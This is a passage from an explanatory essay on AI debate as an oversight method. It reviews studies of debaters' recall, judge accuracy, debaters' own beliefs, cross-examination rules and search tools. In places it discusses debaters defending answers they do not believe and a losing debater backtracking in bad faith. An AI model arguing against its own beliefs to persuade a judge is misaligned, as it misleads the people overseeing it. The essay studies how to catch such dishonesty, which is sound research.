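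The experiment was also only a mild test of recall. The researchers chose developments that the general public doesn't know much about, but training text can still cover an unfamiliar subject well. Facts about Concorde, for example, are easy for a large model to recall. Models recall rare facts much less often, so a test of debate from memory would need to include some. It would also need to record whether the debaters could state the decisive facts before the debate started.

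### Other reasons for weak results

It is tempting to blame failed recall when debate helps less without a passage, but the results have other plausible explanations.

The debaters may have argued badly. GPT-4 argued badly in 2023 even though it had the whole story, and researchers at New York University abandoned debates about computer code because models on both sides made too many mistakes on hard questions. If skill were the main problem, stronger debaters should help a lot. Kenton and colleagues compared debaters ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro and found that the choice of debater affected judges less on closed questions than on questions with an article. This is some evidence that lack of skill isn't the whole explanation, although the comparison used only opening statements.

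The gap between debater and judge may also have been too small. A judge who already knows as much as the debaters has little to learn from them and can be talked out of a right answer. This may have happened when Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself. According to Carro and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

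Poor judging is the explanation with the most direct evidence. In the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, the judges GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each got about 85% of the questions right before reading any debates. Afterwards GPT-5.2 got 90.4% right and Claude Sonnet 4 got 78.9%, though Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). Both judges read debates from the same debaters, so the debaters' forgetfulness cannot explain why one judge improved and the other got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models are poor judges because their training contains many direct questions and few debates.

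Models sometimes judge better than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of claims about COVID-19, people reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while language models playing particular kinds of people reached 78.5%.

These explanations partly overlap with recall gaps. If a debater cannot recall the fact that would settle a question, it may have no advantage over the judge on that question, however much more it knows in general. A small gap between debater and judge could therefore be partly a recall gap. Researchers could test this by asking the debater for the decisive fact before each debate, then comparing the debates where it recalled the fact with those where it didn't. Average accuracy on the whole set of questions cannot show any difference between these two groups.

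### What the debaters believe

Most of these experiments assigned sides, and the "honest" debater was the one assigned the right answer, even though it might have chosen a different answer itself. Kenton and colleagues checked which answer the debater would choose. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of the questions with an article and 84% of the closed questions. On the other 16% of closed questions, a copy assigned the right answer was arguing against the model's own choice, so neither debater was honestly defending the right answer.

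The 84% comes from choosing between two given answers, so it measures something closer to recognition than to recall. The share of closed debates in which the correct side could also recall good evidence may be well below 84%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues had already measured debaters' beliefs in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They put each question to each model five times, took the most common answer as the model's belief, and then reworded the question and asked it again. They dropped any question on which at least one model changed its answer. This removed more than half of the questions and left 145.

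Models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, which is encouraging for debate. But when another model compared pairs of arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as better written, particularly in clarity and relevance. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment could not measure judge accuracy, and there was no decisive fact that the debaters could fail to recall. A similar check of beliefs before debates about facts would show whether the honest debater believed its own side, and a few open questions would show what it could recall.

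### People cannot be copied

In some ways, human stand-ins make debate look worse than it might be with models. Cross-examination is the clearest case. In the OpenAI team's rules, the copy under questioning dates from the moment when the opponent wrote a particular statement, so it cannot adjust its answer to suit later arguments. Since nobody can copy a person, Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes:

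- *Backtracking.* If a debater's answer surprises the opponent, the debate returns to the original statement. The debater commits to the answer, and the opponent may choose a different line of attack.
- *Teams of two.* A teammate leaves the room, later reads the debate only up to the statement in question, and says what it meant. If the debater's own answer looks suspiciously different, the other team can win.

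Backtracking and using a teammate are both weaker than the method they stand in for. Backtracking depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back to avoid defeat. A teammate remembers different things, so two honest people may give different answers because one of them knows more. The debaters can write notes to explain what they mean, which reduces this problem but also gives them a chance to prepare.

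A forgetful model is less likely to produce a false contradiction if the copy sees the debate so far than if it sees none of it. A copy made just after the debater said "Oasis" still has the name in its context and doesn't need to recall it. But the copy may still contradict the debater if the opponent asks about a detail that the debater has not yet mentioned, such as who else played that night. The rules also let the opponent ask about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If an honest copy gets the detail wrong 20% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong answer in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Showing the judge all ten answers would be fairer.

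People also cannot write 16 versions of every speech and pick the best, the way GPT-4-Turbo did. A model that recalls a fact only occasionally might include it in one of the 16. It is unclear how much this would help, because Kenton and colleagues found that choosing the best of four arguments did not make judges substantially more accurate.

### Letting debaters look things up

Developers could give a search engine to models that cannot always recall what they have learned. In the Boardwalk debate this would probably be enough. An article that says "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" will match a search for either the venue or the band, so the direction of the question hardly matters. The debater can then quote the article, which is better evidence for the judge than the debater's word. Michael and colleagues expect debates on open-ended questions to need links to web pages,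 and debates about programs to need tools that run the code.

When Kenton and colleagues gave judge models the article, every model did better by reading it than by following a debate about it. Debate is more useful when there is too much material for the judge to read. In the human debates about stories, judges saw only 3.5% of the text on average and still reached 84% accuracy.

A debater with a search engine also needs to know what to search for. A debater who hears that the Smiths started at the Boardwalk can search for the venue, but in the holiday debate, nothing in "Bali" suggests searching for passport waiting times. The debater must first think that documents might be an obstacle. Searching for general objections may find this one, and a checklist for common kinds of decision would also help, but neither works well for an objection specific to one case.

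Finding the right document isn't always enough. In the 11 lost debates about stories, the debaters had one short text, time to reread it and a strong incentive to win, but still left out important evidence. A debater with thousands of search results has a harder job. The opponent can also search, and may find an outdated article or a source that supports one side of a disputed event. Verifying a quotation from such a source shows only that the source contains those words.

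A search engine also can't supply knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the expert intuition discussed earlier. Barnes and Christiano were most concerned with a model that recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, and they wanted the model to tell people what those consequences are. If the plan is new, no document will list them. An honest debater would have to work them out or recall them from what it has learned, and a search engine could supply only the facts that go into the prediction.
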